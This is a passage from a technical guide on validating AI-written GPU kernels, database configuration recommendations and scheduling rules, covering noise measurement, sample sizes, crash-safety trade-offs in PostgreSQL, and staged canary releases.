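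| RMSNorm after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 points |
| Softmax in attention | 12.8% | −7.9 points |
| Linear layers | 1.9% | −1.2 points |
| Final layer | 0% | 0 points |

A single tolerance for all operations is therefore much too loose for some of them. Real replacements seldom did this much damage, so most accepted kernels are probably far more accurate than the tolerance requires.

Models were usually more sensitive in lower precision. In 90.2% of comparisons with errors of up to 0.0001, more outputs changed in bf16 than in fp32. Larger errors generally changed more outputs, but in 670 of 1,299 setups, at least one increase in the error size reduced the number of changes. A kernel with a smaller error therefore does not always change fewer outputs.

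Adding random errors to Gemma-4-12B's final layer had no effect, but using real replacement kernels there lowered accuracy by more than one point in 9 of 18 trials. Adding errors can help a team set tolerances by showing where small inaccuracies matter. The team also has to test the actual replacements, because added errors cannot show where a kernel has a bug.

The researchers trained a small statistical model on the random-error trials to predict which real kernels would change too many answers. Depending on the limits they set, it flagged 61% to 91% of the replacement kernels that lowered accuracy by more than half a point. They chose some details of this evaluation after seeing the results. Such a model could help decide which kernels to test first, but it misses too many bad ones to replace the test.

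### Why audits of kernels find more faults

Shah and Shrestha found contract violations in 62.1% of 2,638 accepted kernels, while only 4.4% of Wang and colleagues' replacements lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Both results can be right because many faults occur on inputs that a given model never produces. A softmax kernel that overflows at 100 works in a model whose scores stay below 50. A kernel that handles only rows of 4,096 numbers works if every row in the model has that length.

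These faults can still matter later, because someone may reuse the kernel in another model, or an unusual prompt may produce values that no benchmark question did. Testing the whole model therefore cannot replace the kernel tests.

The studies also selected their kernels differently. Wang and colleagues kept only kernels that ran in the model without crashing, and they replaced one operation at a time. These choices leave out failures like those in *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where five AI agents rewrote the kernels of 11 models and each agent produced two sets of kernels per model. When the researchers installed the sets in production-style software, only 22 of the 110 sets ran correctly without changes.

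Most of the failures were easy to notice. Conflicts with the compiler and crashes on unexpected shapes account for 86% of the cases where the researchers removed a kernel and knew why. But some sets of kernels passed every kernel test and then corrupted the model's output. An image generator produced only textures, and a model that simulates a game world returned NaNs.

Some kernels work alone but fail when combined with others. The agents wrote 71 kernels for whole layers that were correct and at least as fast as the originals when tested alone. After the researchers also replaced the smaller operations inside those layers with the agents' kernels, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results. A team should therefore test the exact set of kernels it plans to deploy.

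### A test procedure

The following steps compare a model before and after a change of kernels:

1. Run the old version at least three times on the same questions, including runs with the questions in a different order, and count the answers that differ.
2. Install the complete set of new kernels in the production software, with the number format and batch sizes used in production.
3. Check the model's scores for NaNs and infinities.
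4. Run the new version on the same questions. Count separately the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
5. Compare these counts with the differences between the old version's runs, and check whether confident answers changed.
6. If the new version fails, switch off half of the new kernels and repeat until the faulty kernel or combination is found.

The last step is also useful outside AI. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) describes kernels that passed tests on saved snapshots of a weather simulation, but the snapshots did not cover every state in a full run of 360 time steps. The engineers therefore switched on the new kernels in groups to find which ones caused failures in the full program.

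### Noise between identical runs

The first step matters because a model server can give different answers even when nobody has changed anything. Rane (2026) measured this in *Exact on Paper* with a four-billion-parameter model on 3,380 questions about math, general knowledge and programming. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness.

| Change | Answers with different text | Answers that flipped between right and wrong |
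|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server | 24.56% | 1.38% |
| Sending the same questions in another order | 29.00% | 1.72% |
| Storing the model's working memory of the text in FP8 | 54.23% | 3.36% |

The last change, which saves memory by using an 8-bit format, moved accuracy by only 0.13 points. But compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, and a team that looked only at average accuracy would have missed these 124 changes.

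The noise level is itself uncertain. Rane restarted the server three times, and the number of answers that flipped between any two restarts ranged from 25 to 62. A test that took its noise level from the two most similar runs then rejected the third, even though all three runs had identical settings. The procedure therefore requires at least three runs of the old version.

vLLM, the server software in Rane's study, has a mode that removes this noise by making the kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of which requests they process together. In this mode, all restarts and reorderings produced identical text, and speed fell by about 4%. The FP8 change still flipped 3.91% of the answers. Testing in this mode shows which differences come from the change, provided that the new kernel's order of additions doesn't depend on the batch either. If production does not use this mode, the team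 should also test without it.

Rane used one small model on one consumer GPU, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) found similar noise in an 8-billion-parameter model on data-center GPUs. Rerunning the model, or changing the server software, the number of GPUs or the GPU type, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy.

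Many outputs, such as images and audio, can't be graded as right or wrong. Oliaro and colleagues run the original kernels twice, measure how much each output differs between runs, and treat differences up to the 95th percentile as noise. For language models, they give the original and optimized versions the same preceding text and compare only the next token, so an early difference doesn't make the rest of the answer impossible to compare.

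### How many questions the test needs

Kübler and colleagues test for a loss of accuracy by looking only at the answers that flipped, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the new version is as good as the old one, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose 126 of 6,300 answers flip, 79 from right to wrong and 47 from wrong to right. The difference of 32 is a loss of about half a percentage point. For 126 coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √126, or about 11.2. The observed difference is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

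The number of questions needed for a given loss is approximately

7.85 × share of answers that flip / loss²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If 2% of the answers flip and the loss is half a percentage point, the test needs about 6,300 questions (7.85 × 0.02 / 0.005² = 6,280).

| Share of answers that flip | Loss of 0.2 points | Loss of 0.5 points | Loss of 1 point |
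|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39,000 | 6,300 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 98,000 | 15,700 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 196,000 | 31,400 | 7,900 |

These numbers apply only if both versions answer the same questions. If each version answers its own random sample and accuracy is around 70%, the team needs 7.85 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.005², or about 132,000 questions per version. Most of the extra questions are needed to average out differences in difficulty between the two samples.

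A team that only wants to detect losses can use a one-sided test, as Kübler and colleagues do, and would then need about 4,900 questions instead of 6,300. It can also drop questions whose answers almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions, and the answers to 5,604 of them never flipped. Leaving those questions out cut the test almost in half but kept 89% of the flips caused by a real change in precision.

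Small tests cannot rule out small losses in accuracy. If a test has 1,000 questions and 2% of the answers flip, the chance of detecting a half-point loss is about 20%. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each of their two language-model tests. Their results are strong evidence that catastrophic failures are rare among these kernels, but weaker evidence that the other kernels do no harm.

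Researchers disagree about whether flips alone should block a change. Rane's tool rejects a new version if its flips exceed the noise by more than half a percentage point, even when accuracy is the same. Kübler and colleagues object to fixed limits on flips. In their tests, two 8-bit versions of a model had almost the same flip rates, 8.71% and 9.03%, but only the second had a significant loss of accuracy (0.79 points).

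Their objection is convincing for 8-bit versions, because a team that chooses lower precision expects some answers to change. A kernel meant to do the same calculation in the same precision should cause about as many flips as reordering the additions would. If it causes many more, an engineer should find out why before accepting it.

### A fault that benchmarks missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a fault that lowered the quality of Claude's answers and that the company's evaluations did not detect. The fault followed an ordinary code change by engineers, but an AI-written optimization could fail in the same way.

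In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that selects Claude's next token on Google's TPU chips. The old code ran some steps in bf16 and others in fp32. Because of rounding, these steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and the code sometimes dropped that token from the selection. The engineers believed the new code fixed this, so they removed an earlier workaround.

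That workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug occasionally made it return the wrong ones, depending on the model's setup and how many requests the model handled together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail a moment later, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, spot checks and a small trial release before a full release. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". User complaints led to the investigation, which was harder because two other faults were affecting answers at the same time.

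Grading answers can be a poor way to detect such faults. Suppose one token in 1,000 is wrong, answers are 500 tokens long, and the model recovers from 95% of its mistakes. The errors then spoil only about 2.5% of answers, some of which would have been wrong anyway. But if the team compares the next token at 100,000 positions, it will find about 100 errors, many of them where the correct token was clearly more likely than any other. The team should make this comparison at every batch size it uses in production.

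Anthropic switched to the exact method, which took little extra time. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

### When the kernel is for training

A training kernel can damage a model gradually, so the team should compare gradients before it compares finished models. It runs the model with the original kernel and with the new one, using the same saved weights and the same data. For each layer, the team compares the length and direction of the gradient. It needs both, because comparing direction alone would miss a kernel that makes every gradient 1% too small. The team should repeat this with weights saved early and late in training, since the typical size of the numbers can change.

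The next step is to train with each version and compare the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Even two runs with the old kernel can have different losses, so the team needs several of them to know how much variation is normal. The comparison also has to be long enough to catch problems that build up slowly. In Shah and Shrestha's training run, a growing internal state produced a NaN only near step 250, so a 100-step comparison would have missed it.

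A kernel can be wrong even when the loss curve looks normal, because the loss is an average and an error that affects only rare words or a single layer may barely move it. When several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the team should also check that the copies remain identical.

### Checks from physics

Scientific programs often have no graded questions to test against, but they can be checked against the laws of their field. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, used an AI system to translate two functions of Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, from CPU code to GPU code. One function calculates how a photon scatters off an electron, and the other how an atomic nucleus breaks into fragments. The GPU versions were 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the CPU code.

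Besides the usual comparison with a reference, the researchers checked these properties:

- **Conservation laws:** if a photon with 1.00 units of energy keeps 0.60 after hitting an electron at rest, the electron must have gained 0.40.
- **Valid ranges:** for example, the cosine of an angle must lie between −1 and 1.
- **Use of random numbers:** where the contract requires it, the new function must use exactly as many as the old one. One extra would shift all later random numbers and make the results impossible to compare one by one.
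- **Distributions:** over many simulated particles, selected outputs must have the same statistical distribution as before.
- **Inputs near a decision boundary:** if the program takes one path above a threshold and another below it, a tiny rounding difference can change the path.

The last check also matters for speed. In the nuclear function, the AI system replaced some slow power calculations with multiplications but kept the original calculation where rounding could change a decision. The researchers hid the results of some tests, including those on boundary inputs, from the search. The study covers only two functions, not the full simulation, so it does not show how errors would build up over a complete run.

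A language model's outputs should also satisfy some exact rules. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, apart from rounding. In a model that reads from left to right, changing the last word of a prompt must not change the predictions for earlier positions by more than the usual noise. A team can check both rules on real prompts without knowing the right answers.

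## Checking recommended configurations

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has more than 300 settings. A team cannot tell whether a value is good by comparing outputs, so it has to measure how the whole database behaves. These measurements are harder to interpret than a kernel's timings because settings affect each other and the best values depend on the workload. A faster setting may also have drawbacks that the benchmark does not measure, such as a higher risk of losing data in a power failure.

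### Settings that depend on each other

Suppose an AI system recommends three values for a database on a machine with 8 GB of memory: 2 GB for cached data (shared_buffers), up to 100 connections, and 64 MB for each sort (work_mem). Each value is reasonable on its own. But if all 100 connections sort at once, they need 6.4 GB on top of the 2 GB, and the machine runs out of memory. A benchmark with 16 connections needs only about 3 GB, so it would miss the problem. It might even show a speedup, because larger sorts now fit in memory.

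*A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly PostgreSQL's settings interact. It tested each pair of settings in all four combinations of low and high values. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Transactions per second | Setting B low | Setting B high |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A low | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Setting A high | 11,000 | 9,000 |

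Raising either setting alone adds 1,000 transactions per second, so raising both should give 12,000 if their effects were independent. The actual result is 3,000 lower. Dividing this gap by the average of the four results (10,250) gives an interaction of 29%.

In a first screening, 33 of 55 pairs of settings had an interaction above 15%. This count is too high, because the researchers ran each combination only once and later found that the screening overstated interactions about twofold. A more careful test of shared_buffers and work_mem still found a large interaction, which explained 39% of the variation in performance.

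Fortunately, few settings matter much. Of 116 settings related to performance, only 15 changed it by more than 5% when the researchers varied them one at a time. The interacting settings also formed small groups of at most four. A group of three, with four values each, has 64 combinations, so a team can test all of them three times in 192 runs. (Varying settings one at a time can miss a setting that matters only in combination with another.)

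The right value can also depend on the workload. PostgreSQL uses the setting random_page_cost to estimate how much slower it is to read data from random places on a disk than in sequence. Its default is 4. Lin, Li and colleagues consider this outdated and put the best value for solid-state drives at about 1.1. *MCTuner* (2025) describes a tuning system that combines the official manual, web pages and a language model, with priority given to the manual. It reports that 4 typically performs better. In tests by Lin, Li and colleagues, lowering the value to 1.0 made a write-heavy workload 1.4 times as fast but a read-heavy one 24% slower. A team therefore has to test the value on its own workload.

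### What a faster commit can lose

A database groups related changes into transactions, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. PostgreSQL normally writes a record of each transaction to a log and waits until the record is on disk before it reports success. After a crash, it uses the log to restore the data. The wait makes up a large part of the total time for short transactions. Either of two settings can remove the wait, but their risks are very different.

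Turning off synchronous_commit makes PostgreSQL report a transaction as committed before its record is on disk. This raised throughput by 30% in one engineer's test, described in shayon.dev's *Selective asynchronous commits in PostgreSQL*. If the database crashes, the most recent transactions are lost, even though users have already received confirmation.

A background process writes the waiting records to disk, by default every 200 milliseconds. A record can wait for at most three times this interval, or 0.6 seconds, according to the PostgreSQL 18 manual's chapter *Asynchronous Commit*, as copied by begriffs open source. At 10,000 transactions a second, a crash could then erase up to 6,000 confirmed transactions. A contributor to a PostgreSQL mailing list (archived by The Mail Archive) called this maximum "far too reassuring", because the operating system may wake the background process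 late.

The remaining data is still consistent. PostgreSQL restores transactions in the order they were committed, so it never keeps a transaction that depends on a lost one. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what happens outside the database. In the manual's example, if a bank loses the record of a cash machine withdrawal, the customer still has the cash. Losing half a second of an event log is usually harmless. Each transaction can have its own value for this setting, so one database can wait when committing payments and skip the wait for log entries.

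Turning off fsync is much more dangerous. PostgreSQL then stops making sure its writes reach the disk, and the operating system may hold them in memory and write them in any order. If the power fails, the files can contain a mixture of old and new data, and the log needed to repair them may be incomplete. Good hardware alone does not justify this risk, and PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log* advises turning off fsync only if the whole database can easily be recreated from other data, for example while loading a new database from a backup.

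| Event | synchronous_commit off | fsync off |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL crashes | Recent transactions may be lost | No loss |
| The operating system crashes or the power fails | Recent transactions may be lost | The database may be damaged beyond repair |

With fsync off, a crash of PostgreSQL alone does no harm because the operating system is still running and finishes the writes.

Ordinary benchmarks do not include a crash, so both changes look like pure gains, and a tuner rewarded only for throughput is likely to choose them. PostgreSQL's *Non-Durable Settings* lists them as ways to run faster, but only for sites that do not need durability, the guarantee that confirmed transactions survive a crash. A language model could repeat the tip without the condition. The simplest protection is to exclude such settings from those the tuner may change.

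Other settings have less obvious drawbacks. PostgreSQL regularly makes a checkpoint, writing all changed data to its main files so that recovery after a crash can start from that point. Less frequent checkpoints reduce work in normal operation but can lengthen recovery. Compiler options involve similar trade-offs. GCC's -ffast-math can speed up numerical code by letting the compiler reorder sums and assume that NaNs never occur, but the compiler may then remove a check meant to catch NaNs.

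### A procedure for checking a setting

A team can check a recommended configuration in six steps:

1. Confirm that each setting exists in the installed version, and note its current value and whether changing it requires a restart.
2. Check that the new value is in the allowed range and fits the settings it depends on.
3. List what must not get worse, with a limit for each item.
4. Replay recorded traffic on a copy of the system, first with the old configuration and then with the new one.
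5. Repeat the test at peak load and during failures.
6. Change one setting, or one group of interacting settings, at a time.

The first step is needed because advice from an old manual or forum post may no longer apply. For example, PostgreSQL's wal_level setting had separate values called "archive" and "hot_standby" before version 9.6. Newer versions still accept both names but treat them as "replica", so following an old recommendation causes no error but has a different effect.

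The list in the third step could look like this for a database. The limits are examples.

| What must not get worse | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | No confirmed transaction is lost | Cut the power under load and compare the data with a separate list of confirmations |
| Worst-case delay | 99% of requests finish within 50 milliseconds | Replay the busiest hour |
| Memory headroom | 15% of memory stays free | Open all allowed connections and run the largest queries |
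| Recovery time | The database is back within two minutes | Crash it just before a checkpoint |
| Cost | No additional machines or storage | Compare resource use over a full day |
| Security | Encryption and access rules stay the same | Compare all settings before and after |

Delay needs its own limit for the slowest requests because the average can fall even when they get slower. Suppose 99% of requests take 10 milliseconds and the slowest 1% take 50. A new configuration cuts the 10 milliseconds to 8 but raises the 50 to 200. The average falls from 10.4 to 9.9 milliseconds, although the slowest requests now take four times as long.

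During the replay, the team should send each request at its recorded time. If the test program waits for each reply before it sends the next request, a slow configuration receives fewer requests per second and looks better than it is. Many tuning studies send requests as fast as the database accepts them. This measures maximum throughput, but delay may matter more for a service that normally runs at half its capacity.

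The recording also has to cover the different kinds of load the system handles. One configuration in the study by Lin, Li and colleagues improved throughput by 35.2% on a read-heavy workload. It was 4.3% worse than the default on a write-heavy workload and up to 18.6% worse on TPC-H, a benchmark of large analytical queries. A team that recorded only daytime customer traffic could therefore slow down its nightly reports.

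The crash test has to reproduce the failure that makes the setting dangerous. Stopping only the PostgreSQL process can reveal the transactions lost with synchronous_commit off, but a database with fsync off would pass the same test. To test fsync, the team has to stop the whole test machine abruptly, and repeat this several times because the damage depends on which writes were still in memory. Even repeated clean recoveries don't show that running without fsync is safe, so the PostgreSQL manual is better evidence for this setting than the test.

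Peak tests also matter for model servers. Suppose a model needs 128 kilobytes of GPU memory for each token it is processing, and a tuner raises the limit to 64 simultaneous requests. At 2,000 tokens per request, 64 requests need about 16 GB. If users send 8,000-token documents instead, they need about 66 GB. A test that replayed only short prompts would show higher throughput but not that the server could run out of memory.

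Changing few settings at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem, but changing only one at a time is a mistake when settings interact. In the table of invented numbers above, raising either setting looks like an improvement until both are high. The team should test interacting settings together. As with kernels, each test needs repeated and alternating runs to separate a gain from noise.

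### Trying settings on a live database

A copy of a large database is expensive, and recorded traffic becomes outdated. Some tuners therefore try settings on the live system, where every bad suggestion affects users.

*Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed how risky this was with the tuners of the time. In a test with MySQL, another open-source database, 50% to 70% of the configurations suggested by two earlier systems were worse than the default. Two suggestions allocated more memory than the machine had, and the database hung. Even the best configurations became worse than the default after 75 minutes, as the researchers gradually changed the mix of transactions.

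Their own system, OnlineTune, tries a configuration only if

predicted performance − margin for uncertainty > performance of the default configuration

The right-hand side is the floor. Suppose it is 10,000 transactions a second and the margin is two standard deviations:

| Configuration | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11,500 | 900 | 9,700 | Refuse |
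| B | 10,800 | 300 | 10,200 | Try |

Configuration A has the higher predicted performance, but its prediction is less certain. The predictions come from a statistical model of earlier trials, which is more certain about configurations similar to those already tried. Trying B improves the model's estimates for similar configurations, and A may then become acceptable. A team with a copy of the database could also measure A on the copy before trying it in production.

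OnlineTune starts with small changes to a configuration known to be safe, typically moving each setting by no more than 5% of its range. It doubles this limit after several successes in a row and halves it after several failures. The model also accounts for the current workload, including how many queries arrive, what kinds they are and how much data they read. By default, OnlineTune chooses a new configuration every three minutes.

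In the researchers' tests, OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe suggestions than the systems they compared it with, but some of its suggestions were still worse than the default.

The margin cannot rule out bad trials even if the model is accurate. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a configuration that only just passes the rule has about a 2.3% chance of falling below the floor. In 100 independent trials of such configurations, the chance that at least one falls below the floor is about 90%. A larger margin reduces the risk but slows the search.

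The protection is weaker still if performance changes abruptly. The model's predictions rely on similar configurations performing similarly, but a database may run well with 7.9 GB of buffers and hang with 8.1 GB. OnlineTune therefore also uses fixed rules, such as requiring all buffers together to fit in memory. If a rule repeatedly blocks configurations that the model predicts are safe, OnlineTune tries one of them anyway, and relaxes the rule if such trials go well. This relaxation is sensible for rules of thumb about speed, but a team should turn it off for limits on memory or durability.

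The performance floor can be wrong when the workload changes. Throughput may fall to 3,000 transactions a second at night because fewer requests arrive, so a fixed floor of 10,000 would reject every configuration. If the floor is lowered to 3,000 and stays there in the morning, the tuner could accept configurations that are far too slow. Zhang, Tan and colleagues assume that the default configuration's performance is known or can be predicted for every workload, and that the search starts with at least one safe configuration. A sudden rise in traffic can make the first assumption false during a three-minute trial.

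The rule also protects only the predicted quantity. Turning off fsync raises throughput, so a tuner that follows the rule would still accept it. Safe tuning helps avoid slow configurations, but the other items on the team's list need their own limits or fixed rules.

### How often language models recommend bad settings

Newer tuners use language models to extract advice from manuals and forums, which should reduce the number of trials. GPTuner, for example, has a model read the documentation and suggest a range for each setting. It then runs a conventional search for the best values in these ranges.

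Lin, Li and colleagues gave GPTuner 100 trials on each of three workloads and counted how many were valid, meaning the configuration neither crashed the database nor severely slowed it. They then repeated the test with ranges they had measured themselves.

| Workload | Valid trials, ranges from documentation | Change from default | Valid trials, measured ranges | Change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
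| TPC-C, mostly reads | 68% | +9.0% | 100% | +10.4% |
| TPC-C, mostly writes | 70% | +16.5% | 100% | +19.7% |
| TPC-H | 81% | −3.2% | 100% | +2.9% |

(TPC-C simulates the orders and payments of a wholesale company.)

With ranges from the documentation, 81 of the 300 trials were invalid. Invalid trials mostly waste time on a test copy, but on a live database more than a quarter of the trials would have caused a crash or severe slowdown.

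Measuring the ranges took about 11,000 benchmark runs, although the team has to do this only once for each version of PostgreSQL. The measured ranges did not transfer well to other hardware. On a server with 1 TB of memory, GPTuner with ranges measured on the small machines was 3.3% below the default on the read-heavy workload and 10.6% below it on the write-heavy one. With ranges from the documentation, it was 54.2% and 56.4% below. A tuner can avoid such results by keeping the old configuration whenever no new one beats it.

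Lin, Li and colleagues also tested whether more advice helps. They used E2ETune, a small language model that was trained on past tuning results and proposes a complete configuration in one attempt. Without additional advice, its configurations were 33.6% better than the default on TPC-H.

| Advice given to E2ETune | TPC-H performance compared with the default |
|---|---|
| None | +33.6% |
| Wrong values | −8.3% |
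| Correct values | −2.1% |
| Tuning steps without data | +5.3% |
| Tuning steps and measured data | +35.2% |

The researchers conclude that documentation should explain how to find a good value, because a model given specific numbers stops exploring. But giving the model only the steps for finding a value also removed most of the gain, and adding the measured data brought only 1.6 percentage points more than no advice. The longer instructions may have confused a small model trained on a different kind of prompt. These results better support the claim that a tuner's quality can change drastically with its prompt, so a team should retest a tuner after changing its instructions.

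Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, had a language model read MySQL's source code instead of relying on the manual. Their system, SysInsight, finds which functions each setting affects and which of those functions take the most time under the current load. One of its rules enlarges the main memory cache if the function that searches it for free space takes more than 16% of the running time. Each rule has a confidence score, the share of past uses in which it improved performance. This rule's score is 0.87, so it did not help in about one use in eight.

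In sessions of 20 suggestions, SysInsight made only one suggestion worse than the default on TPC-C and one on SYSBENCH, another benchmark. It also performed 19.9% better than GPTuner on average. For one workload, it chose a cache of about half the machine's memory, which outperformed the 70–80% that manuals commonly recommend.

These results show that checking advice against the running system can make the advice much safer. They are weaker evidence of gains in production, because the comparison started from MySQL's default settings, which experienced administrators usually change. The study also used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and stronger models did better in the researchers' comparison. But even a very capable model cannot determine how a particular database behaves under load without measuring it.

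*PLRTune* (2026) describes the same weakness in hints taken from text. A large share of the recommended settings either had a negative effect or never appeared in a chosen configuration. The studies define a bad suggestion differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. For example, a configuration that is 1% slower than the default counts as bad in the SysInsight study but can still be valid in the GPTuner test. A team should record crashes, violations of its limits and small slowdowns separately.

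### An AI-written scheduling rule at Google

Google uses a program called Borg to assign computing tasks to machines in its data centers. A poor assignment can leave a machine with free memory but no free processor cores, making that memory unusable. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a better rule for choosing the machine. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in production for more than a year by May 2025.

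The rule is short enough to check by hand. Let c be the cores that a task needs divided by the machine's free cores, and m the same ratio for memory. The score of the machine is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives preference to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a task needs 4 cores and 16 GB:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free before | 8 cores, 32 GB | 5 cores, 64 GB |
| c and m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.25 |
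| Score | −3.0 | −4.6 |
| Free afterwards | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 core, 48 GB |

The rule chooses machine 1, which keeps a useful balance of cores and memory. On machine 2, most of the remaining 48 GB would probably stay unused.

Google's engineers developed the rule in a simulator that used past records of tasks and free capacity. They then tested it on more recent records that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and it did better than the existing rule. After they introduced it in all data centers, measurements there confirmed the simulator's results. This match shows that the simulator was accurate enough for this decision, and it is stronger evidence than a good benchmark score alone.

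Simulations of this kind are an established method at Google. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a "digital twin" of Borg. The twin loads saved states of real clusters, runs the scheduling program on them and calculates how much work the machines would get done, so engineers can compare scheduler settings without moving any real tasks.

The design also limited the damage a bad rule could do. Borg first finds the available machines with enough room for the task, and the AI-written rule only ranks those machines. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not place a task on a machine that is too small. Few database settings have such a safeguard, so the success of this rule is weak evidence for letting an AI system change arbitrary settings.

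The engineers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. They preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it penalizes an imbalance between c and m, and that it divides by zero if a task requests no memory, so an engineer can make sure that such tasks never reach it. With a neural network, the engineer would have to find such a case by testing.

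AlphaEvolve also improved the choice of tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The engineers collected input shapes from real use, let AlphaEvolve optimize for half of them, and tested the result on the other half. AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divides the work, not the calculation itself, so the engineers did not have to verify a new algorithm.

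Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026). Customers provide an existing program and a goal, and receive readable code. They must also decide what the system measures. JetBrains, an early customer that makes programming tools, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the release (InfoQ, 2026).

Choosing what to measure is especially important for storage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a new rule for Spanner, Google's distributed database, reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data written to disk for each byte a user saves. Spanner adds to it by regularly merging and rewriting its files. Rewriting less often saves disk writes, but in databases of this type it can also make reads slower and leave more outdated data on the disk. Google DeepMind gives no figures for either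 effect, so a team that wants a similar gain should measure both.

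## Releasing the change in stages and watching it

Most service incidents at Google start with the release of a new program or configuration, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*. Tests before release catch many faults, but a test system never matches the real one exactly, and users send requests that no tester thought of. A team therefore releases a new kernel or configuration in stages and stays ready to return to the old version.

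### Three stages for a kernel

In a shadow run, the new version processes copies of real requests while users still receive the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users receives the new version's answers. If both go well, the team raises that share step by step. The limits in the table are examples.

| Stage | Continue if | Stop or roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: copies of 1% of requests, for one day | Answers differ no more often than between two runs of the old version | A NaN appears where the old version has none, or confident answers change |
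| Canary release: 1% of traffic, through at least one daily peak | Errors, slowest requests and memory use match those of the old version | One of them is clearly worse, or a recomputed result exceeds the tolerance |
| Wider release: 10%, 50%, then 100%, at least a day each | The same measures still match, and the speedup persists | One of them gets worse, or the speedup disappears |

A shadow run exposes the kernel to shapes and values that occur only in real use, such as a prompt with a 30,000-token log file pasted into it. Each shadow machine needs a realistic load. If a service has 100 machines, copies of 1% of the requests should go to a single shadow machine. If they were spread over ten, the batches would be small, and the kernel might never run at the batch sizes used in production. The team also has to block side effects, so that an AI agent in the shadow run can't send a second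 copy of an email.

The canary release shows how users react to the new version's answers, which the shadow run can't do because users never see them. It also shows whether other services can handle the new version and whether memory use grows over several hours. Even a correct kernel can change the load. If requests finish sooner, the server may process fewer of them together, and the kernels then receive inputs of different shapes.

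Rare problems are more likely to appear in a wider release. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and a fault affects one in a million. The fault would appear about once every ten days in a 1% canary and ten times a day in the full service. A wider release also reaches machines with older parts or unusual settings.

During the canary release, the team should compare machines running the new version with machines running the old one at the same time, and plot the two groups separately. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a chart of the whole service.

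At Google, a shared service automates this comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) lists possible next steps, such as continuing the release, rolling it back or alerting a person.

### How large a canary has to be

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests, and the team wants to notice if the new one fails on 0.2%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates, each group needs about

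7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The factor 7.85 again stands for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the result is 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001², or about 23,500.

If the whole service receives 1,000 requests a second, a 1% canary receives 10.

| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests in each group | Time for a canary with 10 requests a second |
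|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 46 hours |

At 0.2%, the canary causes about 24 additional failures before the team has enough data. An immediate full release would cause about 2,350 in the same time.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives similar advice for its own release product. A canary that runs for a few hours to a day can detect a fivefold rise in crashes, and the larger stages are for detecting subtler differences.

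The formula assumes that requests are independent, but 23,500 requests to one machine reveal little about the other 99. The requests may also arrive when traffic is light, and Google warns that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load. The canary should therefore run on several machines and through a busy period, even if it reaches the required number of requests earlier.

If a team checks the results five times and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Tracking many metrics has the same effect. Google recommends perhaps a dozen at most, but even twelve independent metrics, each tested at 5%, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for each metric solves this but requires data from more requests.

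### The same stages for a configuration

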